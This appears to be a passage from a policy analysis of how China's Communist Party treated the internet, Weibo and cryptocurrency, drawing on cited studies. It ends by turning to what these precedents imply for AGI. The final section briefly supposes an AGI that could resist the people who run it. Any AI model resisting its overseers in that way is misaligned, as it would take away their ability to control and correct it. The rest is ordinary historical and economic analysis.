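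If habit matters this much, the Party gained a great deal by starting early. It set up its first controls when a few thousand people were online, and most Chinese users have never been in the habit of reading a foreign news site. Controls are much harder to impose once people depend on a service, as the leadership found with microblogs.

### What blocking has cost

The firewall does not block most scientific journals, but researchers also need a way to find the papers in them. Just before Google left China, the journal *Nature* surveyed nearly 800 Chinese researchers, and more than 80 per cent said they used Google to look for papers.

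*Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) studies inventors before and after the complete block of Google in June 2014. It compares American patents filed by inventors in China with similar patents from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, where Google still worked. Relative to that group, the economic value of Chinese inventions fell by about 8 per cent, or $57,000 each. Inventors in China also drew on a narrower range of knowledge, closer to what they already knew. Those with many collaborators suffered less, and the effect was larger in fields close to basic science.

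Hussinger and Palladini studied how Google's withdrawal from mainland China in 2010 affected academic economists. Compared with economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, those in mainland China published about 28 per cent less after the withdrawal and received about 30 per cent fewer citations. Publications fell by almost 40 per cent among the quarter of mainland economists whose work had previously had the most impact. They fell by about a fifth among those with foreign co-authors, whom they could presumably ask for help.

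These losses are relative to what similar people achieved elsewhere, and Chinese science as a whole grew quickly throughout the period. The two results are also hard to combine. If most people had already lost access to Google's search engine after the events of 2010, a comparison that starts in 2014 measures only the remaining damage. A comparison with Taiwan and Hong Kong assumes that economists in all three places would otherwise have followed the same path, although mainland universities were changing fast. The 28 per cent figure looks high for the loss of one search engine. But in each study, people who had other sources lost less, which is what one would expect if access to information was the cause.

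Companies lost too. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, by Kong, Lin and colleagues, found a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at firms that relied on foreign knowledge. *Panda Games*, by Wang, Yu and Zhang (2020), found that after Google left, firms with foreign operations issued rosier annual reports than purely domestic ones, presumably because investors could no longer use Google to check what a company said about its business abroad. It also found that these firms' share prices became less informative. Insiders could then sell their shares at a higher price.

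The government sometimes lifts a block that hurts people it needs. In January 2013 it blocked GitHub, an American site where programmers share code. Chinese software engineers protested loudly and access returned within days, but historians and journalists have not managed to get the sites they need unblocked.

### What the Party gave up and what it built

The Party did give up some control in the 1990s. Before the internet, it owned every newspaper and television station, and people with a grievance could reach few others beyond their neighbours. By the mid-2000s, bloggers were exposing corrupt officials to readers across the country. The Party also let private companies with foreign shareholders run the main channels of communication, conceding control over organisations and money that Mao would never have given up.

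The Party then spent two decades building a different kind of control, based on monitoring people as well as censoring publications. An official in 1990 could stop a newspaper from printing an article, but he could not see who had read it, who their friends were, or whether forty of them had just met in a park. The companies that might have become independent powers now employ the moderators, check users' identities and pay many of the running costs. These controls have also weakened research, left investors with worse information and slowed foreign connections.

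On balance, the Party gained more control of a new kind than it lost of the old. It did not plan this from the start, and it took a risk in the early years, since nobody in 1996 knew whether the filters would keep up with the network. It is harder to tell whether the Party would have refused the internet without filters. The leadership let scientists connect in 1994, before it had any rules for the network, and sold access to the public for a year before issuing them. But those users were few, and most were scientists or business people. By the time tens of millions were online, the controls were in place, so the Party never had to choose between an unfiltered internet for the whole country and none at all.

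## Allowing growth first and restraining it later: microblogs

The government had its main controls on the internet ready before most Chinese people were online. But the Party restrained microblogs, Twitter-like services for short public posts, only after hundreds of millions of people had signed up and some had become famous for political comment. Unlike filtering, this delayed restraint takes away something people already have.

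Growth and restraint overlapped for microblogs, because Sina, which ran the largest one, was deleting posts within the service's first year. But until 2012 people could post without giving their names, and until 2013 private citizens could gather larger audiences than most newspapers had.

### From Fanfou to Weibo

China's first microblogs, including Fanfou, opened in 2007. After deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, the government blocked Twitter and shut Fanfou and most of its domestic rivals. Sina launched its own microblog, Weibo, on 14 August, about five weeks after Fanfou closed. Sina was a safer operator from the Party's point of view because it had run a large news portal under Chinese censorship for about a decade.

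Sina built Weibo around famous people. It told every employee to sign up at least 20 celebrities or opinion leaders, and paid a bonus of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan for each top name. Sina put a letter V on the accounts of users it had verified, and people called those with huge followings "Big Vs". They included film stars, but also lawyers, investors and journalists.

The number of microblog users rose from 63 million at the end of 2010 to 195 million by mid-2011, according to *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017). Sina Weibo had over 500 million registered accounts by the end of 2012, but Fu King-wa of the University of Hong Kong found that 59 per cent of the accounts he sampled had never posted anything, and that about ten million users wrote 94 per cent of all messages (South China Morning Post, *Almost all Weibo messages are generated by just 5 per cent of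 users*).

### The Wenzhou crash

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Passengers and local people posted about it on Weibo before the newspapers had the story. Users circulated pictures of diggers burying a wrecked carriage and asked whether the railway ministry was hiding evidence. They grew angrier when rescuers found a small girl alive after officials had said there were no more signs of life. *Social media shift*, an article reposted on the academic mailing list MCLC, calls the episode "a signal moment in the Internet's coming of age in China".

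Officials asked internet companies to find and delete critical posts, but could not keep up. The premier, Wen Jiabao, went to the crash site and promised an investigation. In December the investigators blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor management, and the government punished 54 officials.

### What the leadership gained from tolerance

Local officials in China control the local press and write the reports that go to Beijing, so national leaders often hear about local failures late or not at all. Because national authorities regulated Weibo, it gave them a source of information that local officials could not easily edit.

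Qin and colleagues searched for politically sensitive material in 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013, which they estimate to be about 95 per cent of the total. They found 2.5 million posts containing words related to protests, 1.3 million related to strikes and 5.3 million related to corruption. These totals overstate how much people discussed these subjects. When the researchers read a random thousand of the protest posts, only 317 were about protests, which suggests roughly 800,000 in all. Most of the 317 discussed past events or made general comments, and only two of the thousand concerned a future protest.

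Even so, the posts could be used to predict strikes. Users in a typical prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) wrote 2.5 posts with strike-related words on an ordinary day and 48 on the day before a strike. An alarm that went off whenever anyone used such a word would have caught 115 of 130 strikes a day early. It would also have gone off on 104,241 of the 346,020 prefecture-days in the study, or about 900 times for each strike it caught. Qin and colleagues estimate that reading all the posts behind those alarms would take 2,080 hours, about a year's work for one person, which a government could easily manage.

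Officials in Chengdu used Weibo this way in May 2013, when residents called for a Saturday demonstration against a chemical plant. The city government declared that weekend working days and ordered students to attend school. A few hundred people turned up to protest, while a similar protest in Kunming on the same day drew more than 10,000.

Weibo was less useful for catching corrupt officials. Qin and colleagues compared two groups: 200 officials whom the state later charged, and 480 similar officials whom it did not. Between two and seven months before the charge, the charged officials appeared in an average of 3.9 posts that also mentioned corruption, and the others in 0.4. But two-thirds of the charged officials had not appeared in any such post, while about a quarter of the others had. A single accusation was therefore weak evidence against an official, though many accusations together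 were stronger evidence.

The leadership also used Weibo to speak to the public. Government bodies, state media and public institutions such as schools held around 600,000 accounts and wrote about 4 per cent of posts on politics and economics.

A later paper by Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, found that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes from city to city between 2009 and 2017, despite the censorship. Tolerating social media may therefore have left the government with more strikes to deal with, even if it could see them coming.

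### Which posts the censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tried to infer the censors' aims from the posts they deleted. During the first half of 2011, the researchers collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then checked which had been deleted. The posts covered 85 topics, from the artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Censors deleted about 13 per cent of them.

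The researchers then found 87 sudden surges of posts and identified the event behind each. When the event was a protest, or something else that might bring people together outside the government's control, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during the surge than at other times. It was 1 point lower during surges about government policies and 4 points lower during surges about other news.

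Censors were about as likely to remove a post praising the government as one attacking it. They removed about 80 per cent of both kinds in three cases with a potential for collective action, and about 10 per cent of both in three policy debates, including one on the one-child policy. They even deleted posts about a run on salt, prompted by a rumour that its iodine protected against radiation. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed at a high rate at all times.

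That study left out microblogs and could not include posts that websites held back before publication. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) addressed both gaps with an experiment in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. Between April and July 2013, they opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, including Sina Weibo, and submitted 1,200 posts. They randomly varied whether a post concerned a collective-action event and whether it supported the government. Writing about such an event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, while criticising the government had no clear effect.

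The researchers also set up a small social media site in China, closed to the public, and asked their software supplier how to run it. The supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, they estimated that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

### Who was speaking

Later researchers have doubted that the censors cared so little about criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* argues that fear of collective action cannot explain all the censors' decisions, and cites leaked censorship orders as evidence that the Party also bans news that threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examine the 2013 study in light of official consultations, in which the government invites comments on a policy. Its tolerance of criticism it has asked for doesn't show how it treats other criticism.

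The experiment's most important limitation is that it used new accounts that nobody followed, so it could not detect whether censors would treat a famous critic differently. It also ended in early July 2013, before the Party's main measures against such people. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied which users the platforms reported to the government. They found that the content of a post mattered less than commonly thought, and that the companies often reported people because of who they were, especially if they had influence. A lawyer with a million followers might therefore attract police attention for something milder than calling a mayor a thief, which an unknown user could do without having the post removed.

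### The crackdown, step by step

The Party tightened its control of people on Weibo over about eighteen months:

1. **Real names, March 2012.** The authorities required users to give the companies their real names, though they could still display a pseudonym. Three years later the companies had not fully carried this out.
2. **Suspensions, spring 2012.** After the fall of the politician Bo Xilai, rumours of a coup spread online. On 31 March, Sina switched off comments on posts for three days. It later began suspending anyone who wrote five "sensitive" posts for 48 hours.
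3. **Arrests, summer 2013.** Police began arresting hundreds of users for spreading "rumours". The Sunday Times' *How China silenced its online critics* (2014) dates this from June.
4. **A meeting with the Big Vs, 10 August 2013.** Lu Wei, the head of the internet regulator, met a group of influential users. They endorsed "seven bottom lines" for online speech, among them the socialist system, the national interest and truthfulness.
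5. **Charles Xue, 23 August 2013.** Police in Beijing detained Xue, a Chinese-American investor with 12 million followers who had been at the meeting. They accused him of paying prostitutes, but on state television he also confessed to posting irresponsibly.
6. **The court interpretation, 9 September 2013.** China's top court and top prosecutor announced that someone who posted a defamatory falsehood could face criminal charges if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 shared it. The maximum sentence was three years.

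The thresholds made popularity a risk for authors, who could not control how many people shared their posts. A post by Xue would have reached 5,000 views if one in 2,400 of Xue's followers had read it. In April 2014 a Beijing court sentenced the blogger Qin Zhihui to three years in prison. He had falsely claimed, among other things, that the government paid a huge sum in compensation to a foreign victim of the Wenzhou crash.

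Ren Xianliang, a senior internet official, had already declared success in November 2013. "The sky of the cyberspace has cleared up," he said, according to the Associated Press' *China loses 27.8 million microblog users in 2013* (2014).

### How much activity fell

Published figures on Weibo's decline seem to conflict because they count different things. ChinaFile's *Closing Time?* (2014) gives counts of very heavy posters (at least 40 posts a day on 20 or more days in a month) from a study by researchers at East China Normal University, who followed 1.6 million users from 2011 to 2013. International Business Times' *Number Of Chinese Microbloggers Fell* reports the government's estimate of how many people used any microblog, and the Associated Press' *China has 649m people online* gives the figure for the following year. China Digital Times quotes Weibo's filings with the American securities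 regulator.

| What it counts | Change |
|---|---|
| Very heavy posters in the university's sample | 300,394 in December 2012, 114,062 in December 2013 |
| All posts on Sina Weibo (Qin and colleagues) | Down about 30 per cent from 2012 to 2013 |
| Posts on protests, strikes and corruption (Qin and colleagues) | Almost unchanged from 2012 to 2013 |
| People using any Chinese microblog | 308.6 million in 2012, 280.8 million in 2013, 249 million in 2014 |
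| Monthly users of Sina Weibo (company filings) | Up 34 per cent in the year to March 2014, to 144 million |

Newspapers widely reported that posts had fallen by as much as 70 per cent. The number of heavy posters fell by roughly that much, but the number of posts probably fell much less. Heavy posters are also an odd group to rely on, since many accounts that post 40 times a day belong to marketing firms. Weibo's filings count people who log in only to read about film stars, so readership could have grown while fewer people posted.

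At the same time, many users were moving to WeChat, a messaging app Tencent had launched in 2011. The government's report attributed the fall in microblog users to such apps and did not mention the crackdown. Meng's *9pc fewer weibo users in China amid internet crackdown* cites a survey in which 37 per cent of those who gave up microblogs in 2013 had turned to WeChat. The number of heavy posters had also begun to fall well before Xue's arrest. It was almost 430,000 in March 2012, so about two-fifths of the decline between then and the end of 2013 had happened by the end of 2012.

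But people move to a new app gradually, and daily posts from the university's sample fell by half within two weeks of Xue's arrest. The move to WeChat cannot explain that drop. The two causes also overlap, because some people chose WeChat to talk to friends without the risk of posting publicly.

It is harder to explain why posts on protests and corruption held steady. Qin and colleagues infer that the people who left had mostly posted about their private lives, and that the government still found the sensitive posts useful. But their figures compare whole years, and the harshest measures came only in the last months of 2013. Xi had also begun a large anti-corruption campaign, which gave people more cases to discuss. The study's categories also do not cover arguments about constitutional government, which several of the silenced Big Vs had become known for discussing.

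The crackdown probably mainly harmed a small number of influential political writers, while much of the everyday conversation moved to WeChat. He Weifang, a liberal law professor who closed his account, cited exhaustion and personal attacks, and added that "the influence of Weibo has not been as great as I expected".

### Influential accounts since 2013

The Party kept removing people who used a large following for politics. In January 2014 an account apparently belonging to Wang Gongquan, a billionaire activist just out of prison, appeared on Weibo and quickly vanished. In 2016 the regulator had platforms close the accounts of Ren Zhiqiang, a property developer with more than 30 million followers, after he criticised Xi's demand that state media be loyal to the Party. In 2020, after Ren wrote an essay mocking Xi, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption.

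Weibo users lost more of their anonymity. The platform began enforcing real-name registration in earnest in September 2017, showing users' approximate locations in April 2022, and displaying the legal names of commentators with more than 500,000 followers in late 2023. Even a record of loyalty did not fully protect commentators. Hu Xijin, who had about 25 million followers and had edited the nationalist newspaper Global Times, fell silent for three months in 2024 after posting an interpretation of the Party's economic policy. In September 2025 the regulator began a two-month campaign against posts that spread pessimism.

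Weibo survived as a business, with 567 million monthly users in December 2025, about four times as many as in early 2014. When the crackdown began, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, had around 50 million followers, nearly as many as the most-followed actress. By October 2026, actors, singers and television presenters had the most followers.

### A strategy or slow learning?

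The leadership clearly chose to tolerate Weibo in some sense, since it had closed almost every domestic microblog in July 2009 and could have done so again. Qin and colleagues believe that it weighed the value of the information against the danger and left most sensitive posts alone for that reason. Their evidence shows that tolerance was useful, but leaders may have discovered this only later, and no public record shows them making this calculation in 2009.

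The restraint was clumsy, which suggests that nobody had planned it. If the government had meant to let Weibo grow and then restrain it, it would presumably have collected users' names at the start, when there were few users. Instead it waited two and a half years to require them, then let the companies ignore much of the rule. The courts had to stretch an old defamation law to cover reposts. In 1957 Mao told officials privately that he was letting critics talk in order to expose them, but nobody has produced a similar document about the Big Vs.

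The timing fits two explanations. The measures of spring 2012 followed a scare, the Bo Xilai affair, as the theory of fearful rulers predicts. No comparable scare preceded August 2013, but the leader had changed. Xi took over in November 2012, and on 19 August 2013, four days before Xue's arrest, he told propaganda officials that the internet had become the main battleground for public opinion. Online critics had been about as influential a year earlier, but the previous leaders seem to have found them tolerable.

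Most likely, the Party deliberately filtered calls to action from the beginning but was slow to see that individual users could become rival authorities. Sina had created that second problem to sell advertising.

### Why late restraint worked

The Party could act late because it had only a few companies to deal with. Four portals ran the main microblogs, and by early 2011 Sina had more than half of the active users and nearly 87 per cent of the time people spent browsing. All four needed state licences. China Digital Times describes a study of some 3,500 Weibo users in 2012, which found that censors deleted about 12 per cent of their posts, most often within an hour. The staff and software for tighter control were therefore already at work.

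The influential users were also few and easy to find. Verified users had proved their identity to Sina to get the V badge. Ten million people wrote nearly all the posts, and a few thousand of them set the topics, so the police could change the conversation by frightening a small number of users.

Finally, Weibo ran on Sina's own computers, so the company could switch off comments, hide a search term or erase an account for everyone at once, and users had no copy of the service they could run themselves. They also lost very little that they used every day. The sudden block on Instagram in 2014 pushed many people to look for ways around the firewall, whereas most Weibo users could still follow their favourite singers and talk to friends on WeChat.

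Restraint did not end the danger of protest, which the censors cared about most. In November 2022, after a fire in a locked-down district of Urumqi killed ten people, protests against the government's Covid restrictions broke out in several cities within days. People posted videos of the protests faster than censors could delete them, and some protesters in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The police stopped the protests within about a week, and in December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

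## Banning one version and building another: cryptocurrency and the digital yuan

Sina could silence a Weibo user because Weibo ran on Sina's computers. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, runs on thousands of computers with different owners, so the Party had no single company to summon. Instead, it banned a version of the technology that the state cannot direct and replaced it with versions that the state can. This mainly protected the Party's control of organisations and money.

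### Why a public blockchain is hard to govern

A blockchain is a list of transactions, and many computers keep identical copies of it. Anyone can join a public one, such as Bitcoin's, without giving a name or asking permission. Users approve each payment with a secret number called a key. Some of the computers, known as miners, gather new payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The winner adds its block to the list and earns new bitcoins. Someone who wanted to erase an old payment would have to redo the puzzles for its block and every later block faster than the rest of the network could add new ones.

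Police can order a bank to freeze an account or reverse a transfer, but with Bitcoin, only the holder of the key can move the money, and no operator can undo a payment. This weakens China's capital controls, its limits on moving money across the border. A Chinese citizen can normally buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Someone who wants to move more can buy bitcoins with yuan from a seller inside China and sell them for dollars on an exchange abroad, without any bank seeing money leave the country.

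The yuan stay in China, so this works only if someone there will sell bitcoins for yuan. Miners were natural sellers, because they earned bitcoins and paid their electricity bills in yuan.

A central bank also steers the economy by setting interest rates and regulating bank lending. It would lose some of that influence if people saved and paid in a currency whose supply is fixed by a computer program. Bitcoin's price swings too much for most people to use it that way. Stablecoins are more practical because their issuers promise to keep each token at a set value, such as one dollar.

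Public blockchains can also weaken censorship. In April 2018 censors were deleting an open letter by Yue Xin, a Peking University student who had asked the university about an old rape case. Someone attached the letter to a payment on Ethereum, another public blockchain, and the censors could not remove it. But few people read news this way, and in 2019 the internet regulator began requiring Chinese blockchain services to register and check their users' identities.

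### Restrictions from 2013 to 2021

The central bank and four other bodies issued the first restrictions on bitcoin on 5 December 2013 (Xinhua, *China warns against use of Bitcoin*, 2013). The restrictions barred banks and payment companies from handling bitcoins but let private individuals trade them at their own risk (Mcdonald, *China bars banks from handling bitcoins*, 2013). At this stage the policy looked more like the early treatment of microblogs than a ban.

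Trading grew anyway, and by 2016 yuan trades seemed to make up more than 90 per cent of the world's Bitcoin trading. That figure was inflated because Chinese exchanges charged no fees, so customers could trade back and forth for free. China's foreign reserves fell by about a trillion dollars between mid-2014 and January 2017. Bitcoin can have caused only a little of that, but officials were closing every route they could find for moving money out of the country. In January 2017 they inspected the largest exchanges, which then introduced fees, and most of the trading disappeared.

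On 4 September 2017 seven bodies led by the central bank banned initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling tokens it has just created. They called the offerings illegal fundraising and ordered the organisers to return the money. By one official count, about 105,000 people in China had put 2.6 billion yuan into such offerings in the first half of that year. The announcement also barred trading platforms from exchanging tokens for ordinary money, and the main exchanges ended trading in mainland China within two months. Many of their customers moved to exchanges abroad or traded directly with one another.

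In May 2021 a cabinet committee called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining as well as trading, and provinces began closing mines. In June the People's Bank of China, the central bank, summoned several large banks and Alipay. Its statement, *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*, lists illegal cross-border transfers of assets among the dangers of cryptocurrency trading. In September the state planning agency and ten other bodies banned new mines and ordered existing ones to close over time, citing their electricity use, carbon emissions and small contribution to the economy.

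That same month, ten state bodies outlawed the remaining cryptocurrency business. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* made it illegal financial activity to exchange, price or issue cryptocurrencies, or to serve Chinese residents from an exchange abroad. Staff in China who worked for such an exchange became liable too. No company could have "cryptocurrency" in its name. The ten bodies did not make it a crime to own bitcoins, but they warned investors that courts might void their contracts and leave them with the losses.

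The stated reasons were fraud, gambling, money laundering, and threats to financial order and "social stability". Financial regulators in democracies share most of these worries, so the notices are weak evidence that leaders feared for their own power. Other governments mostly chose something closer to filtering. Japan, for example, began licensing exchanges in 2017. Licensing would have been riskier for China, because even an honest exchange that checks identities lets customers turn yuan into something they can sell abroad.

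### Did the miners leave?

The best-known estimates of where Bitcoin is mined come from the University of Cambridge. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) put China's share of Bitcoin's computing power at 75.5 per cent in September 2019 and at practically zero in July and August 2021. The share then jumped, according to *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). A Reuters report republished by GulfBase (2025) gives later figures from two data companies, Hashrate Index and CryptoQuant.

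| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | About 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| November 2025 | 15–20% | CryptoQuant |

China's share of the world's mining power had already fallen a long way before the ban. Total mining power dropped by 38 per cent in June 2021, which Rauchs says was roughly China's share just before the crackdown. That drop was real, because anyone can estimate the total from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without knowing where they are.

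The figure of zero is much less reliable. The Cambridge researchers work out locations from the internet addresses of miners in a few large groups, called pools. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, these pools covered only 32 to 38 per cent of all mining, and most had once been based in China. Miners can also fake their location with a VPN. The researchers doubt that anyone could have built enough hidden mines to restore a fifth of world mining in a month. They think many Chinese miners had kept mining behind foreign addresses and stopped hiding their location once they felt safer. Probably most miners switched off in June, and some switched back on over the summer while appearing to be in Germany or Ireland.

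Sales of mining machines also point to a recovery. Canaan, a large manufacturer, made 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the region produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere, and a source at a manufacturer said that indebted local governments had built too many data centres. The ban therefore required some localities to give up income they needed, and enforcement seems to have weakened where electricity was cheapest.

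### A blockchain that only approved members can run

On 24 October 2019 Xi told a Politburo study session that China should treat blockchain as an important breakthrough in developing its own core technologies and try to lead the field. He also called for regulation. Bitcoin's price rose by as much as 40 per cent within about a day. People's Daily soon warned readers that supporting blockchain did not mean supporting speculation in cryptocurrencies.

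The Blockchain-based Service Network, which opened for commercial use in April 2020, put this distinction into practice. Its founders were the State Information Center, a government research body; the state companies China Mobile and China UnionPay; and Red Date, a private technology firm in Beijing. The network rents out computing power and ready-made software in data centres across China, so small companies can run blockchain applications cheaply.

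The mainland version is permissioned, meaning an operator decides who may run the computers that keep the ledger. The operator knows every member, can expel any of them, and can have the others correct or hide an entry. Users pay in yuan, so the network needs no miners or coins. A separate international version connects developers outside China to public blockchains such as Ethereum.

Permissioned membership removes the features the Party objected to, but those features were the main reason to put up with a blockchain's slowness and expense. A permissioned blockchain can still be useful to organisations that don't trust one another. For example, a bank, a shipping company and a customs office could share one record of a cargo so that its owner couldn't borrow against it twice. But if they all accept an operator chosen by the state, an ordinary database run by that operator might work just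 as well.

### How the digital yuan works

The central bank began research on a digital currency in 2014 and trials in late 2019, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). The research started soon after the first restrictions on Bitcoin and three years before the exchanges closed, so the state was restricting Bitcoin and working on its own digital currency at the same time. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a planned currency backed largely by dollars and other foreign money, and Chinese central bankers said publicly that Libra made their own project more urgent.

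In *Deputy Governor of the PBC Explains in Detail*, deputy governor Lu Lei (2025) describes the digital yuan's design. The central bank makes the rules and runs the core system, while commercial banks open digital wallets for customers, look after the money and check for money laundering. Lu contrasts this with cryptocurrencies, which circulate outside both the central bank and licensed institutions. Everyday payments go through accounts. He reserves blockchain for special uses such as trade finance, where the central bank can add "regulatory nodes" that let officials see transactions as they happen.

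Identity checks grow stricter as the sums grow. During the trials a personal wallet had one of four levels:

| What the user provides | Most the wallet can hold | Largest single payment |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 10,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan |
| Phone number and identity document | 20,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
| The same, plus a bank account | 500,000 yuan | 50,000 yuan |
| The same, plus a visit to a bank | No limit | No limit |

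The central bank calls this "managed anonymity". A shopkeeper doesn't learn who the customer is, but the central bank can follow the money. Even the first level is not truly anonymous, because Chinese phone companies register customers under their real names. Central bank officials reply that phone companies are not allowed to simply give the bank those names, though the police can get them. Users lose a good deal of privacy compared with cash, but little compared with Alipay or a bank card, because the state can already trace those payments.

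On 1 January 2026 the central bank turned digital yuan balances from claims on itself, which earned no interest, like banknotes, into deposits at commercial banks. These deposits are insured, and they earn interest if the wallet is in the owner's real name. Banks had worried that digital cash would draw deposits away from them, as Lu acknowledged in China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026). They can now lend most of the money out. The interest is also a small reward for giving the bank one's name. If wallets pay the 0.05 per cent that the big state banks set for ordinary demand deposits in May 2025, a balance of 10,000 yuan earns 5 yuan a year.

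### Who uses it

By the end of September 2026, users had made 4.3 billion digital yuan payments worth about 31 trillion yuan. Alipay, WeChat Pay and similar companies handled more than 1.2 trillion online payments in 2023, according to the central bank. At that rate, they handle 4.3 billion payments in less than a day and a half.

Lu counted 230 million personal wallets in November 2025. Even if individuals had made every payment up to then, they would have averaged only about 15 per wallet since the trials began. One purpose of the digital yuan was to reduce the dominance of a few private companies in smartphone payments, but individuals used it little in more than five years of trials, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research's *なぜ、デジタル人民元は「デジタル預金通貨」へ移行したのか* (2026). Shoppers already had payment apps that worked. In 2023 the city of Changshu began paying its public employees in digital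 yuan, and the South China Morning Post later found workers in the area moving their pay straight into ordinary accounts, partly because the digital yuan earned no interest.

Large transfers have grown much faster. In September 2026 there were 12 per cent more payments than a year earlier, and their total value was 123 per cent higher. The average payment doubled from about 9,400 yuan to 18,800, or roughly $2,800. Few people spend that much at a shop, so most of the growth presumably comes from companies, banks and government offices. China Daily lists subsidies, migrant workers' wages and loans to suppliers among the uses.

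The digital yuan is also used for international payments. It accounted for about 95 per cent of the value moved on mBridge, a platform that lets banks in several countries pay one another without using dollars. By November 2025 mBridge had handled 4,047 payments worth 387 billion yuan. That total is tiny beside China's trade, but the platform could matter a great deal if the United States cut Chinese banks off from the dollar.

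### Stablecoins and tokenised assets

In July 2025 the United States passed a law to regulate and promote dollar stablecoins. Hong Kong, which has its own financial rules, began licensing stablecoin issuers in August, and Reuters reported that the mainland government was considering stablecoins backed by yuan. But in September officials told companies to halt their trials, according to Cointelegraph's *China bans stablecoin and RWA issuance by foreign and domestic companies*.

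At a meeting on 28 November, thirteen bodies reaffirmed the ban and applied it to stablecoins, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*. They objected that issuers could not properly identify customers and that people could use the tokens to launder money or send it abroad illegally.

A new notice replaced the 2021 one on 6 February 2026. 廖 and 夏 (2026), in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, find that it keeps most of the old wording, including the order to close existing mines. Mok (2026), in *Circular on Further Guarding Against and Dealing with Risks*, writes that nobody may now issue a yuan-linked stablecoin abroad without explicit approval.

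The regulators were more open to tokenised assets, digital tokens that carry a right to something such as a property or the income from a loan. Chinese companies may use domestic assets to back tokens they issue abroad, once they have filed with regulators and obtained consent (李珣 and colleagues, 2026, *峰回路转，柳暗花明*). Here too, the state accepted the technique on condition that it could identify and approve the issuer.

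### What the Party gave up by refusing

China lost some successful companies, including Binance, now the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which started in Shanghai in 2017 and left within months. Savers lost a legal way to hold a risky asset that later rose enormously in price, though others avoided losses and fraud. China kept the hardware business, which is the part most like its other industries, and companies such as Canaan may still design, make and sell mining machines there.

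Mining was a small part of the Chinese economy. Miners worldwide earned roughly $15 billion in 2021, and even half of that would have been about 0.04 per cent of China's GDP. Nobody in the leadership seems to have argued that China needed Bitcoin for its defence or standing, as earlier leaders had argued about the atomic bomb. By that measure cryptocurrency was not a strategic technology, and the Party could ban it without giving up much.

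The digital yuan was also never meant to do the same job as cryptocurrency. A traceable yuan is no use to someone who wanted bitcoins to speculate or to move savings abroad. The digital yuan could serve the state even if shoppers didn't adopt it, but a state-directed AI would have to work about as well as the private systems it replaced.

Digital money as a whole has a better claim to be strategic. Zhang (2026), in *The e-CNY*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, writes that it directly concerns "national financial sovereignty". Dollar stablecoins could spread the use of dollars in countries where China would like people to use the yuan. The theory of fearful rulers predicts that such a foreign danger will make leaders more willing to accept risks at home. In the summer of 2025, China's leaders apparently considered allowing private stablecoins, then decided against it. They may have judged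 the foreign danger to be small, or thought that the digital yuan and mBridge would counter it well enough. Without those alternatives, refusing private stablecoins would have been harder.

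## What the precedents imply for AGI, argument by argument

Forecasters draw conflicting lessons from this history. Some think the Party will refuse to build AGI for fear of losing power. Others think it will build AGI and manage it much as it manages the internet. Still others expect a crash programme like the one that produced China's nuclear bomb. Some cases support each view, partly because the cases differ so much. In the table, "gain" and "cost" refer to the policy the Party chose, so the cryptocurrency entries describe the results of the ban.

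| Case | Political control at stake | Control given up | Outside threat | Gain | Cost | Later tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science in the 1950s | People, ideas | Some over scientific ideas | Severe | Silenced critics | Lost scientists and teachers | 1957, 1966 |
| Bomb, missile, satellite | People, ideas | Some, inside closed institutes | Severe | Weapons, standing | Money and engineers other fields needed | From 1966 |
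| Scientists trained abroad | People | Some, where skills were scarce | Severe, then moderate | Rare expertise | Risk of leaks and departures | 1968, 2025 |
| 863 Program | Organisations, money | Choice of projects | Moderate | Competition for funds | Cronyism in small fields | From 1991 |
| Internet | Public information, organisations | Monopoly on mass communication | Weak | Growth, new surveillance | Poorer access to foreign research | From 1996 |
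| Microblogs | Public information, organisations | Huge audiences for private citizens | Weak | Warning of unrest | Rival voices, wider protests | 2012–13 |
| Cryptocurrency | Organisations, money | Some private trading at first | Weak | Firmer capital controls | Lost companies | 2017, 2021, 2026 |

The Party tightened some controls in every case, but it did not withdraw all the freedoms it had allowed. Biologists can still teach genetics, and private companies still run the main websites.

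Leaders in the seven cases never had to worry that the technology would act against its owners. A warhead stays in its bunker until someone gives an order. Weibo gave the Party's rivals an audience but could not become a rival itself. If an AGI could resist the people who run it, leaders would face not only a political danger but also the risk of losing control of the technology, for which these cases provide no precedent.

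### Refusal

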